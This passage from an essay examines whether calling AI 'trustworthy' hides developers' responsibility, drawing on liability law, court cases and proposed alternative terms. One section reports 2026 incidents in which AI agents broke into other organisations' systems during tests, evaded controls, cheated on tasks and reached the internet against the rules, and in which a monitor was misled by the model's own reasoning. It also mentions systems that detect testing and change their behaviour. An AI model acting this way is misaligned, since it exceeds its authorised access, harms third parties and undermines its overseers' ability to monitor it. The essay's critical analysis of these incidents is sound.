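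Much of the Guidelines' content then reached the law. EUobserver counts five of the seven requirements in the 2021 proposal. The Commission left out environmental and social well-being, which it considered too vague for a legal act. The Act also bans social scoring, one of the deleted red lines. This evidence suggests that the Guidelines helped prepare for regulation rather than delay it, and Stamboliev and Christiaens, despite their criticism, call them the Act's "political forerunner". It is unclear how much the word "trustworthy" contributed. The Commission might have proposed much the same law after guidelines for "responsible" or "reliable" AI.

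Industry could also have gained from changes to the law's content, without delaying it. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) says that heavy lobbying left the Act "severely watered down", while industry celebrated improvements it had won at the last stage. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and its judgement depends on how strict it thinks the Act should have been. If it is right, companies got much of what they wanted by lobbying to change the rules, without needing to persuade anyone that AI was already trustworthy.

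## Whether courts, laws and regulators let organisations blame the system

Companies lobby over liability rules partly because those rules determine who pays when an AI system harms someone. An organisation that might have to pay may try to blame the system. Courts and legislators can reject this excuse without asking whether anyone called the system trustworthy. So whether the law allows the excuse is a separate question from whether the word "trustworthy" helps organisations make it.

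### Moffatt v. Air Canada

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the website's chatbot, the airline offered reduced fares to bereaved customers, and people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued. But the answer linked to a page on which the airline ruled out claims made after the journey.

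Moffatt paid full fare in both directions and applied for a refund within a week. In February 2023, after months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that the chatbot's reply had linked to the correct page. The airline offered a $200 coupon instead of the refund, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

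In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this implied the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". People often quote his words as Air Canada's own argument.

This argument would have been just as weak if a person had given the advice, because employers are generally responsible for what their staff tell customers at work. So Air Canada would not have helped its case by persuading the tribunal that its chatbot was like an employee. The law has long held companies responsible for their human agents, which is a reason to doubt the fear among critics of "trustworthy AI" that treating machines as agents will excuse the companies behind them.

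Rivers called the argument "a remarkable submission". He wrote that although a chatbot is interactive, "it is still just a part of Air Canada's website", and the airline is responsible for everything on its website. He found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada also claimed that its contract terms protected it but did not give the tribunal a copy. Rivers ordered the airline to pay $812.02, which included $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

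Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was "inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot", or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Neither side's case depended on whether Air Canada had ever described the chatbot as trustworthy.

The decision is a limited test of the excuse, because an employee represented the airline and barely argued the point, and a small-claims ruling does not bind other courts. Rivers also based liability on a lack of care, so Moffatt might have lost if the airline had tested its chatbot thoroughly. The decision addresses only the deployer's responsibility. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, and Rivers did not discuss who had built it or whether any outside developer was responsible.

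### California's ban on the autonomy defence

The California Legislature went further in *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025). A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed someone may no longer argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". If an applicant sued over the job-ranking program in California, neither the software company nor the bank could use this defence. The law firm Baker Botts, which calls the ban "narrow but targeted", says the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

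California's AB 316 is good evidence that legislators reject blaming the system as a defence, but poor evidence that companies had used it successfully. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), reports no case in which the defence had worked, and its only example of an attempt is Air Canada's. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, also called *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), describes it as a "theoretical defense" that nobody seemed to have used in the state and that would probably fail. Baker Botts, however, writes that some developers have tried it.

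Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read the ban as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The version the two committees analysed did not address this, but the final law still lets defendants present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and whether other people or organisations were at fault.

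A developer cannot argue that its system acted by itself, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the system would do. To win a negligence case, a claimant normally has to show that the defendant created an unreasonable risk of *foreseeable* harm. The Assembly committee quoted a prediction from an earlier analysis that the bill would rule out the foreseeability argument too. But the final text expressly allows evidence on foreseeability, so the law does not close what Matthias called the responsibility gap.

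The developer and the deployer can also still blame each other. The software company could argue that the bank ignored its instructions, and the bank could argue that the company hid the program's faults. Sometimes one of them will be right, so forbidding the argument would be unfair. But the applicant still has to prove every part of the claim, perhaps against two defendants who know far more about the program.

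The Senate committee's analysis also quotes the National Institute of Standards and Technology's hope that managing AI's risks will "enhance trustworthiness". It then supports the principle that humans are responsible for harm, however autonomous their tools are. Legislators can evidently accept the language of trustworthy AI and still refuse to let companies blame the AI for harm.

### Defective products in the European Union

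In the EU, some people injured by AI will be able to claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products and counts software as a product. Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them.

The new rules cover products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text set the start a day later, but the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed it. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* also gives 9 December as the deadline for member states to put the rules into national law. Products already on the market before that date stay under the old rules, which date from 1985.

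Several provisions make it hard for a manufacturer to blame the product:

- When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale.
- Manufacturers can usually escape liability for defects that probably arose after sale, but not if the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update within their control.
- A manufacturer owes the injured person no less because a third party also contributed to the harm.
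- No contract can limit what the manufacturer owes the injured person.

Under the last of these, a company that advertised trustworthiness could not avoid liability by disclaiming control in its contract, at least for the injuries the directive covers.

The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. If a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

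A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence resembles the argument that nobody could have foreseen the harm. A company can't rely on it merely because it didn't know about the defect itself. Courts will have to decide how this defence applies to the strange errors that Rathkopf and Heinrichs describe, where the general risk is known but a particular error may be impossible to find in advance.

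The larger gap is that the directive covers only some kinds of harm: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. The manufacturer of the learning lift in Matthias's example could be liable under the directive if the lift broke the executive's ankle, but not if it only made the executive miss a meeting. The directive would also not help Moffatt, the applicants whom the job-ranking program wrongly rejected, or the 300 people whom the lender wrongly refused.

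The directive also mostly leaves out deployers. A bank is not liable under it merely for using a program it bought, although the bank could count as the manufacturer if it built the program itself or resold it after substantial changes. People can still sue deployers under contract law, data-protection law or national rules on fault, which the directive leaves in place.

### Lost jobs, lost loans and the AI Act

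In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order AI providers to produce evidence and, under some conditions, presume that a provider's fault had caused the harm. The proposal was meant to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*.

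The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop the proposal, because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the US vice-president, JD Vance, had just criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, but that the proposal was already in trouble. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* reports that one of the Parliament's committees thought the proposal premature and unnecessary. The Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025.

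As a result, a person injured by a robot gets help with evidence that a person wrongly refused a loan by a program does not. The borrower often needs that help more, because an injury is at least visible, while the borrower may not know that a program was involved.

The AI Act partly fills this gap by requiring companies to account for their conduct. Its main duties have yet to take effect. They apply to high-risk systems, which include programs that rank job applicants. The provider will have to manage the system's risks, document how it works, make human oversight possible, monitor the system after sale and correct faults. The deployer will have to follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, keep the system's logs and tell people when it uses the system to help make decisions about them. In many cases, those people will be able to ask the deployer to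 explain the system's role in a decision.

These duties fall on organisations, and regulators will be able to fine those that neglect them, whatever the system did by itself. But victims do not receive the fines, and the Act gives them no right to compensation. A rejected applicant might get an explanation under the Act but have to claim damages under another law.

### Claims of safety as grounds for a lawsuit

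A company that calls its product safe or trustworthy can be held to that description. Under the Product Liability Directive, courts deciding how much safety people could expect from a product must consider how the manufacturer presents it, including its labelling. If a household robot labelled as trustworthy around small children injures a child, the parents could cite the label as evidence of the safety they were entitled to expect. The label would probably matter only in borderline cases, because a robot that breaks a child's fingers is defective however it is labelled.

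American officials are relying on a similar idea in lawsuits against OpenAI, maker of the chatbot ChatGPT. Florida sued first, in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company in one heading of marketing ChatGPT as "Trustworthy, Reliable, and Safe", and denies in the next that it is reliable or trustworthy. The state also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The suit makes ten claims, including negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

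Under Florida's consumer-protection law, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. Florida alleges, among other things, that OpenAI falsely assured the public that ChatGPT was safe and adequately tested, and exaggerated its ability to do complex tasks. The state cites, for example, advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm, and Altman's comparison of one model to a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". It also alleges that the advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

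Florida also alleges that ChatGPT's human-like manner is a deception by the company, because its first-person pronouns and emotional language falsely suggest human characteristics. Ryan and Freiman worry that attributing human traits to AI will draw attention away from developers, but Florida is suing a developer partly because its product appears human.

On 14 October 2026 eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people to plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also consider these harms foreseeable and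 accuse the company of misleading people about its safety testing.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that "no system can be perfect", and that it would keep adding safeguards. It also wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. The company had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. Fortune notes that all the states' allegations may concern events before then, though the states doubt that the newer version is any safer. OpenAI defended its protections instead of blaming the chatbot, and that defence presupposes that building them was the company's job.

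The states still have to prove these allegations. "Trustworthy" is also Florida's summary of OpenAI's marketing. The statements it quotes in support are mostly about safety and what ChatGPT can do, and these are easier to test. American courts tend to treat vague praise as sales talk that no reasonable buyer takes literally. If the lender sued the vendor of its screening program, it would do better to rely on the promise of a 1% error rate than on the word "trustworthy". A company that wants to sound reassuring without taking on much legal risk therefore has a reason to prefer a vague word like "trustworthy" to a specific promise.

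The label could protect companies much more directly if a law attached benefits to it. SB 813, a California bill of 2025, would have done something similar. According to the Senate committee, courts would have presumed that a company was not liable for harm from an AI system if a private body approved by the state's attorney general had certified it, though claimants could have tried to rebut the presumption. A company with such a certificate could have admitted that its system failed and still been hard to sue. The bill was still in committee in June 2025. The EU's directive is stricter, because compliance with legal requirements excuses a manufacturer only if that compliance caused the defect.

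### How developers explained the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, each disclosed that its AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. No human at either developer had told the agents to attack these organisations, so both developers could have blamed the system.

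News reports such as WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* and Fatimah's (2026) *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* suggested that OpenAI had blamed its models when it disclosed the hack. But the statement by Altman that Fatimah quotes begins "We had a significant security incident", where "we" is the company. As with Air Canada, the best-known version of the excuse blames the system more bluntly than the organisation's recorded words do.

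Both developers later published longer explanations, and Anthropic changed its mind about the main cause.

| Account | What it attributes to the model | What it attributes to people and organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | Took real systems for part of a simulation | A wrongly configured test environment that left internet access open |
| Anthropic, September | Biased reasoning and recklessness | The same mistake, and checks before release that missed the problem |
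| OpenAI, August | Evading controls, cheating on tasks and taking actions nobody had directed | Reduced safeguards, training that may have encouraged cheating, and early signs that managers did not understand |

In its first report, Anthropic named Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment was involved, and said it had told the model there was no internet access. It considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the model. TechSpot quotes the company as admitting that there was a "failure of operational security" and that its models were not "perfectly aligned", meaning that they did not always behave as intended. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in late August, Anthropic added that it had deliberately run the models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

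By September, Anthropic had concluded that its models had discounted strong evidence that the systems were real. It regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It still thought that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents, but wrote that Claude should behave well even when other protections fail.

This revision moved part of the explanation from the test environment to the model. Anthropic trained the model, so the September account is more damaging to the company than the earlier one, even though the change might look like the evasion that Ryan fears. A wrongly configured environment may be partly another firm's fault and is fairly easy to fix, whereas a reckless model is a fault in the developer's main product. Under California's law, a developer in this position could present evidence of its partner's mistakes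 but could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously, so blaming another company is still the more useful excuse.

Anthropic's mistake about Claude's beliefs is also relevant to proposals to let AI systems account for their own actions. When the company tested whether its newer monitoring programs would have caught the incidents, one type missed the most serious case because it relied on the model's own reasoning that nothing real was at stake. An investigator who relied on a system's explanation could make the same error.

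OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) comes closer to blaming the system. It warns of AI agents that take "dangerous actions that no human directed", and calls the incident a warning shot for the world as well as for the company. But it also describes OpenAI's own failures. In late May, staff had noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet against the rules, but the managers who dealt with a related problem in early July did not understand what this meant. The company restarted the tests, and the intrusion into Hugging Face followed.

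If the remaining defence in court is that nobody could have foreseen the harm, that admission could weaken it, because it is evidence that employees saw earlier signs. OpenAI could answer that employees who noticed some rule-breaking could not necessarily have foreseen an attack on another company.

Both accounts come from companies with an interest in how others see the incidents, though each arranged for outsiders to investigate. The important word in both is "misaligned", which a reader could take to mean either that the model disobeyed, as an employee might, or that the developer failed to make what it intended. Neither explanation relies on the company having called its models trustworthy, so anyone worried about language that hides developers' responsibility should probably pay as much attention to "misaligned" and "rogue" as to "trustworthy".

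State officials did not accept the agents' independence as an excuse. On 3 August 2026, before OpenAI published its full account, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen other attorneys general wrote to Altman. They called the incident OpenAI's "misconduct" and complained that the company had not checked whether its test environment was isolated. They also noted that OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents only after Hugging Face had detected it, which fits OpenAI's own timeline. They argued that OpenAI's "inability to control" its products made its position worse.

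They asked the company to stop such tests until it had shown it could run them responsibly, to protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and to preserve its records, including any staff concerns about safeguards. Six of the fifteen states were among the eight that sued in October and, according to Fortune, accused OpenAI of "giving life" to rogue models. The records will help show whether the company had enough warning to foresee what its agents did.

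## Proposed replacements for the term

Some proposed replacements for "trustworthy AI" describe the machine, while others describe the people around it. A new term would not by itself change anyone's legal duties, because regulators can demand a company's records whatever the company calls its product, but it might change what people ask after a failure. Whether a replacement addresses the charge that "trustworthy AI" hides developers' responsibility depends on whether it makes clearer who must answer when something goes wrong.

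### Reliable AI

Ryan would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" or drop the term. He writes that reliable AI "places the burden of responsibility" on those who develop, deploy and use it, because a machine can be reliable without feeling anything or being open to blame.

Calling an AI system "reliable" avoids implying that the machine is responsible, but it does not identify who is. Calling a lift reliable, for example, does not tell us whether the manufacturer, the owner or the maintenance engineer should answer for its faults. If the lender's screening program wrongly refuses 300 people, we can call it unreliable, but the vendor and the lender can still blame each other. Ryan's request that the field also put more effort into making organisations trustworthy does more to identify who should answer for such errors.

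Dorsch and Deroy, whose experiment compared the two labels, also defend reliable AI by asking what a morally trustworthy machine would add. Their main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child welfare staff decide whether to investigate reports of mistreatment. The tool combines hundreds of pieces of data into a score out of 20, which estimates how likely child welfare services are to be involved with the family in the long term. If the score reaches a set threshold, staff must investigate. Otherwise they decide for themselves, using the score as one piece of evidence.

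When a tool scores the risk that a child is being abused, a wrong score can leave the child in danger or put an innocent family through an investigation, so staff need to know when to rely on its scores. Dorsch and Deroy argue that giving the tool a conscience would not help. A decent person can be bad at estimating the risk of abuse, and if the tool reported that fear had influenced its score, staff would still have to work out why. We rely on people's good character when we have no record of their performance, as when you let your partner cut your hair for the first time. But developers can measure how well a program performs when it is trained on past cases with known outcomes.

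Dorsch and Deroy therefore want the tool to give a second score for how reliable the first is, and to explain that second score. For instance, it might report 90% confidence in a score of 18 because a parent recently faced drug charges, and add that its confidence would be 20% without those charges. They cite experiments in which such confidence scores helped people judge when to rely on an AI's advice.

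This is a sensible proposal, but the second score has to measure the right thing. One of their suggestions is the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of a program's alarms that were correct) and recall *R* (the share of real cases in which it raised an alarm):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A program with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 score of 0.72. That figure describes its performance over a whole set of test cases, so staff cannot use it to judge whether the score for a particular family is a guess. They could use the probability estimates that Dorsch and Deroy also mention, if the program is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence.

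A good second score, showing how confident the tool is in the first, would help settle who should answer for a mistake. If staff followed a score the tool had marked as doubtful, their agency would have to explain why. If the tool was often confident and wrong, its developer would have more to explain. But developers could add this feature whether they called the tool reliable or trustworthy.

Dorsch and Deroy also propose that scientific and policy writing use "trustworthy" only where it means more than "reliable". This would remove the word from many brochures, but probably not from the EU Guidelines, in which the expert group also asks for fairness, privacy and accountability.

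Calling a tool reliable also leaves out the value judgements behind its design. Somebody decided that the screening tool should predict involvement with child welfare services, which is not the same as danger to a child. Staff have noticed that the score tends to rise as reports accumulate, and parents in custody disputes sometimes report each other repeatedly. The tool could therefore predict involvement reliably and still direct suspicion at the wrong families. A reliable system can also serve a bad purpose, as Metzinger warned. If a government uses an accurate program to pick out dissidents in a crowd, the people who chose that use should answer for it.

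One could define "reliable" broadly enough to mean reliably fair, reliably private and used for a decent purpose. Like "trustworthy", it would then be a short label for a long list of requirements, and most people would see only the label.

### Responsible AI

"Responsible AI" is already widely used, but responsibility, like trustworthiness, is a human trait. Anyone who rejects "trustworthy AI" because machines cannot be trustworthy should reject "responsible AI" for the same reason. It may even be the worse term, since the critics fear that people will hold machines responsible.

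Applying words like "responsible" to people's conduct, not just to AI, would be a small but useful change. The OECD does this in the phrase "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI", and some philosophers recommend that policies ask us to be trustworthy and responsible *about* AI. Such wording implies that some people can fail to meet these standards, though it does not identify them.

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, use "responsible AI" for what organisations do internally to manage risks, and "trustworthy AI" for systems whose good results outsiders have verified. They compare this to buying a car, where we rely on official safety tests and records of how the model does on the road, not just the dealer's word. In their usage, "responsible AI" does point to an organisation, but to a part of it that outsiders cannot see and managers can close.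 Meta, for example, has disbanded its Responsible AI team, and Microsoft its Ethics & Society division.

The linguist Emily Bender and the journalist Decca Muldowney object to talk of responsible *use*. In their August 2026 newsletter *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, they argue that people who acknowledge AI's harms but leave room for using it responsibly are in an "untenable middle ground". They describe six habits of people who defend this position. Some hear criticism of the technology as an attack on its users. Others accept that it is dangerous for people in general but insist that they know how to check its output. Bender and Muldowney ask how such users could know that they are safe.

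Bender and Muldowney criticize the systems, the companies behind them and the governments those companies influence, rather than users' personal ethics. This matters for responsibility because a company that urges customers to use its product responsibly can blame them when it fails. But deployers and users do have duties. If the lender ignored a clear warning that the program misjudged self-employed applicants, it would have used the program irresponsibly, and we need to be able to say so. Most of the six habits are faults in how people argue, and Bender and Muldowney admit that not everyone has these faults, so the habits do not show that responsible use is impossible.

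Their remedy is more useful than their diagnosis. They want people to stop grouping different technologies as "AI" and to ask what need each one meets and whether something else could meet it. Their example is software that turns images of text into editable text, which journalists used long before chatbots and can defend without also defending chatbots. Specific names also make it easier to identify who is responsible. "AI refused my loan" gives an applicant nobody to complain to, whereas "the lender refused my loan using the vendor's screening program" names two companies.

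### Trustworthy organisations

Other proposals keep the word "trustworthy" but apply it to people and institutions. Singh and Mayer, in *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*, argue that nobody can judge whether an AI system is trustworthy without considering the organisation that uses it. They adapt an established model that bases trust on ability, benevolence and integrity. Of these, a program can have only ability, while an organisation such as a bank can have all three.

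In *Mapping the Stony Road toward Trustworthy AI*, Rieder, Simon and Wong (2021) call for a "trustworthy AI culture" that extends beyond any single organisation. Freiman reports that they want the public to take part in this culture because they doubt that technical standards can meet the moral requirements of trust. Those requirements include attention to the interests of the people a system affects, especially the most vulnerable. They conclude that we should ultimately trust only "the democratic and political culture surrounding these products".

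A healthy political culture would probably make it easier to hold companies to account, since journalists would investigate them and voters would care about the results. But a particular person or organization still has to pay damages or explain why someone was refused a loan. If everyone in a democracy shares responsibility for AI, the vendor's share may look very small. The proposal is therefore more useful as an explanation of what keeps companies honest than as a replacement for the term.

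*Ethical AI*, a post on a Springer Nature website about a similar phrase, comes closest to passing the test. It proposes replacing "ethical AI" with the ethical governance of algorithmic systems by "people who remain answerable for every one of those verbs", meaning "designed", "trained", "tested" and "deployed". That wording divides the work into stages, so readers can ask who did each one. But few people would repeat the full wording, and its short form, "ethical governance of algorithmic systems", leaves out the people responsible.

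### Claims that outsiders can check

A company can call itself trustworthy as easily as it can call its product trustworthy. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) therefore want developers to make *verifiable claims*, which are statements that could turn out to be false and whose evidence others can examine. Like the EU expert group, they compare AI with aviation, where manufacturers did not earn passengers' trust through publicity campaigns about safety.

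The group, which included researchers at OpenAI and Google, recommends ten steps. Some would let outsiders test developers' claims through independent audits, rewards for people who find bias or safety flaws, and publicly funded computing power for academics. Others would help people investigate failures. Developers would share information about incidents, and standards bodies would require audit trails for safety-critical systems, similar to the logs Bryson recommends.

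This makes it much clearer who must answer. When the vendor promises that its program wrongly refuses only 1% of good applicants, the lender knows who made the promise and what would count as breaking it. The vendor could avoid having to answer by promising less, as Hawley's account of trustworthiness allows. Brundage and colleagues partly address this problem by pointing out that the same methods let customers, regulators and campaigners make more specific demands. For example, a lender could refuse to buy any program without a stated error rate and the data behind it.

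Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that a developer that publishes its system's weaknesses gives regulators, competitors and people who might sue information they can use against it, while a developer that publishes little avoids this. Voluntary disclosure may therefore put the more honest company at a disadvantage, which is a good reason to make disclosure compulsory for systems that can do serious harm.

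Brundage and colleagues accept that some important claims cannot be verified and that government oversight is still necessary. They add that a developer's trustworthiness also depends on its values, whether it involves the communities it affects, and what recourse it offers people it harms. For example, a vendor could prove its error rate and still ignore applicants who complain.

### What a certificate would have to show

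Papakonstantinou and colleagues want independent bodies to certify AI systems. They argue that buyers cannot tell careful developers from those that merely advertise their care, and so discount every developer's claims, which leaves careful developers earning nothing extra. They cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

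They set five requirements for a certification scheme, which the table applies to the loan-screening program.

| Requirement | What it would mean for the program |
|---|---|
| Comparable results | The certifier measures rival programs in the same way |
| Evidence about the system in use | The certifier examines how the lender's staff use the scores, how the companies track mistakes and how applicants can appeal |
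| Evidence of benefit as well as risk | The program improves access to loans for people who can repay them |
| Independence | The certifier has no conflict of interest and publishes its methods |
| A result that buyers can use | A lender can compare ratings before choosing a vendor |

The scheme's lowest tier would rely on evidence that many developers already collect, and higher tiers would require stronger proof of benefit. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten existing instruments, including NIST's framework, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and a Swiss consumer label. They rated none "strong" on impact, and only the Swiss label "strong" on giving the market a clear signal. They also note that advanced systems increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, which is another reason for certifiers to study systems in use.

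These requirements would make a certificate much more informative than the word "trustworthy" in a brochure. But none of the seven ratings Papakonstantinou and colleagues report for each instrument concerns who must answer for a failure. Their scheme covers appeals and other redress only as one part of evaluating the system in use. The 300 people the program wrongly refused might not learn from its certificate how to get their applications reconsidered.

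A certificate could also become a new excuse. The vendor could present it as proof of care, and the lender could say that it had reasonably relied on it. Both could blame the certifier, which could reply that the vendor had supplied misleading evidence. Papakonstantinou and colleagues recognise that industry might capture the certifiers, and recommend that bodies representing the public oversee them and that regular checks test whether different certifiers reach consistent results. They also observe that companies tend to treat minimum legal standards as sufficient. Companies could treat the lowest tier of a certificate in the same way.

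They do not want certification to replace regulation. In June 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a law creating a similar pilot programme, in which independent organisations will assess whether AI systems meet the state's safety and governance goals. Whether such schemes protect companies from blame will depend on what legal effect legislators give a certificate. California's SB 813 would have made certificate holders harder to sue. A better rule would let a company use its certificate as evidence that it took care, without creating a presumption that it did, and would require the certificate to name who handles complaints, who corrects errors and who compensates people. The certificate should also lapse when the developer makes a major change to the system, because the certifier's evidence would then be about a different product.

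### Healthy distrust

Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Healthy distrust in AI systems* that even a certified system can deserve distrust. They imagine a health insurer that raises premiums or refuses cover using a program that estimates people's risk of illness and has passed every independent test. They think a customer could justifiably distrust the program, partly because the insurer earns more by overestimating risks, even if it doesn't overestimate them.

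They define healthy distrust as a careful or negative attitude, partly rational and partly emotional, towards a particular use of AI in a particular setting. It can exist alongside trust, so the same customer might be happy for a doctor to use the program to decide which tests to order. Ryan could accept this kind of distrust, because it is directed at the insurer's use of the program and does not require the program to have motives.

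Paaßen and colleagues use the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger to explain why the insurer and the customer are in different positions. People take a *risk* when they make a decision that could lead to harm, and face a *danger* when the harm would come from outside, including from other people's decisions. The insurer takes a risk by using the program, while the customer faces a danger. For Luhmann, trust applies only to risk, so it makes little sense to ask the customer to trust the program. The distinction is also useful for assigning responsibility, because it draws attention to whoever decided to use the program.

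The insurer's financial incentive is a good reason to investigate the insurer, but a weaker reason to keep distrusting it after independent audits have repeatedly found no overcharging. Distrust can also lead people to reject correct information, as Paaßen and colleagues report, although they cite psychological research in which distrustful people did better in unusual situations, where routine strategies fail. They accept that healthy distrust may delay useful systems, but think the delay is worthwhile for many current uses of AI.

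Distrust also depends on trusting something else, such as one's own experience. A doctor who has made a diagnosis many times can tell when a program's answer looks wrong, but a patient usually cannot. Even someone who sees a problem may be unable to act on it, because an employer requires staff to follow the program or a welfare office uses it to decide claims. Paaßen and colleagues conclude that individual distrust is often not enough and that institutions or regulators have to act. Healthy distrust is therefore useful to the public and to inspectors, but it does not oblige anyone to respond to their concerns.

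### Why the term will probably stay

Freiman predicted in 2022 that "reliable AI" would probably not replace "trustworthy AI", even though philosophers had good reasons to object to the older term. The people who write about AI are too numerous and varied to adopt a philosopher's vocabulary, and some scholars would defend the older term. Governments were also already basing legislation on it. Freiman thought correcting everyone's usage would arguably waste limited resources.

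The prediction has been correct so far, since both the OECD and the EU have kept the term. Freiman advises scholars to focus instead on who holds power over AI, for example by drawing attention to justified distrust and by working with communities that have had little say in how companies build these systems. Scholars could do this even if companies keep using the word "trustworthy".
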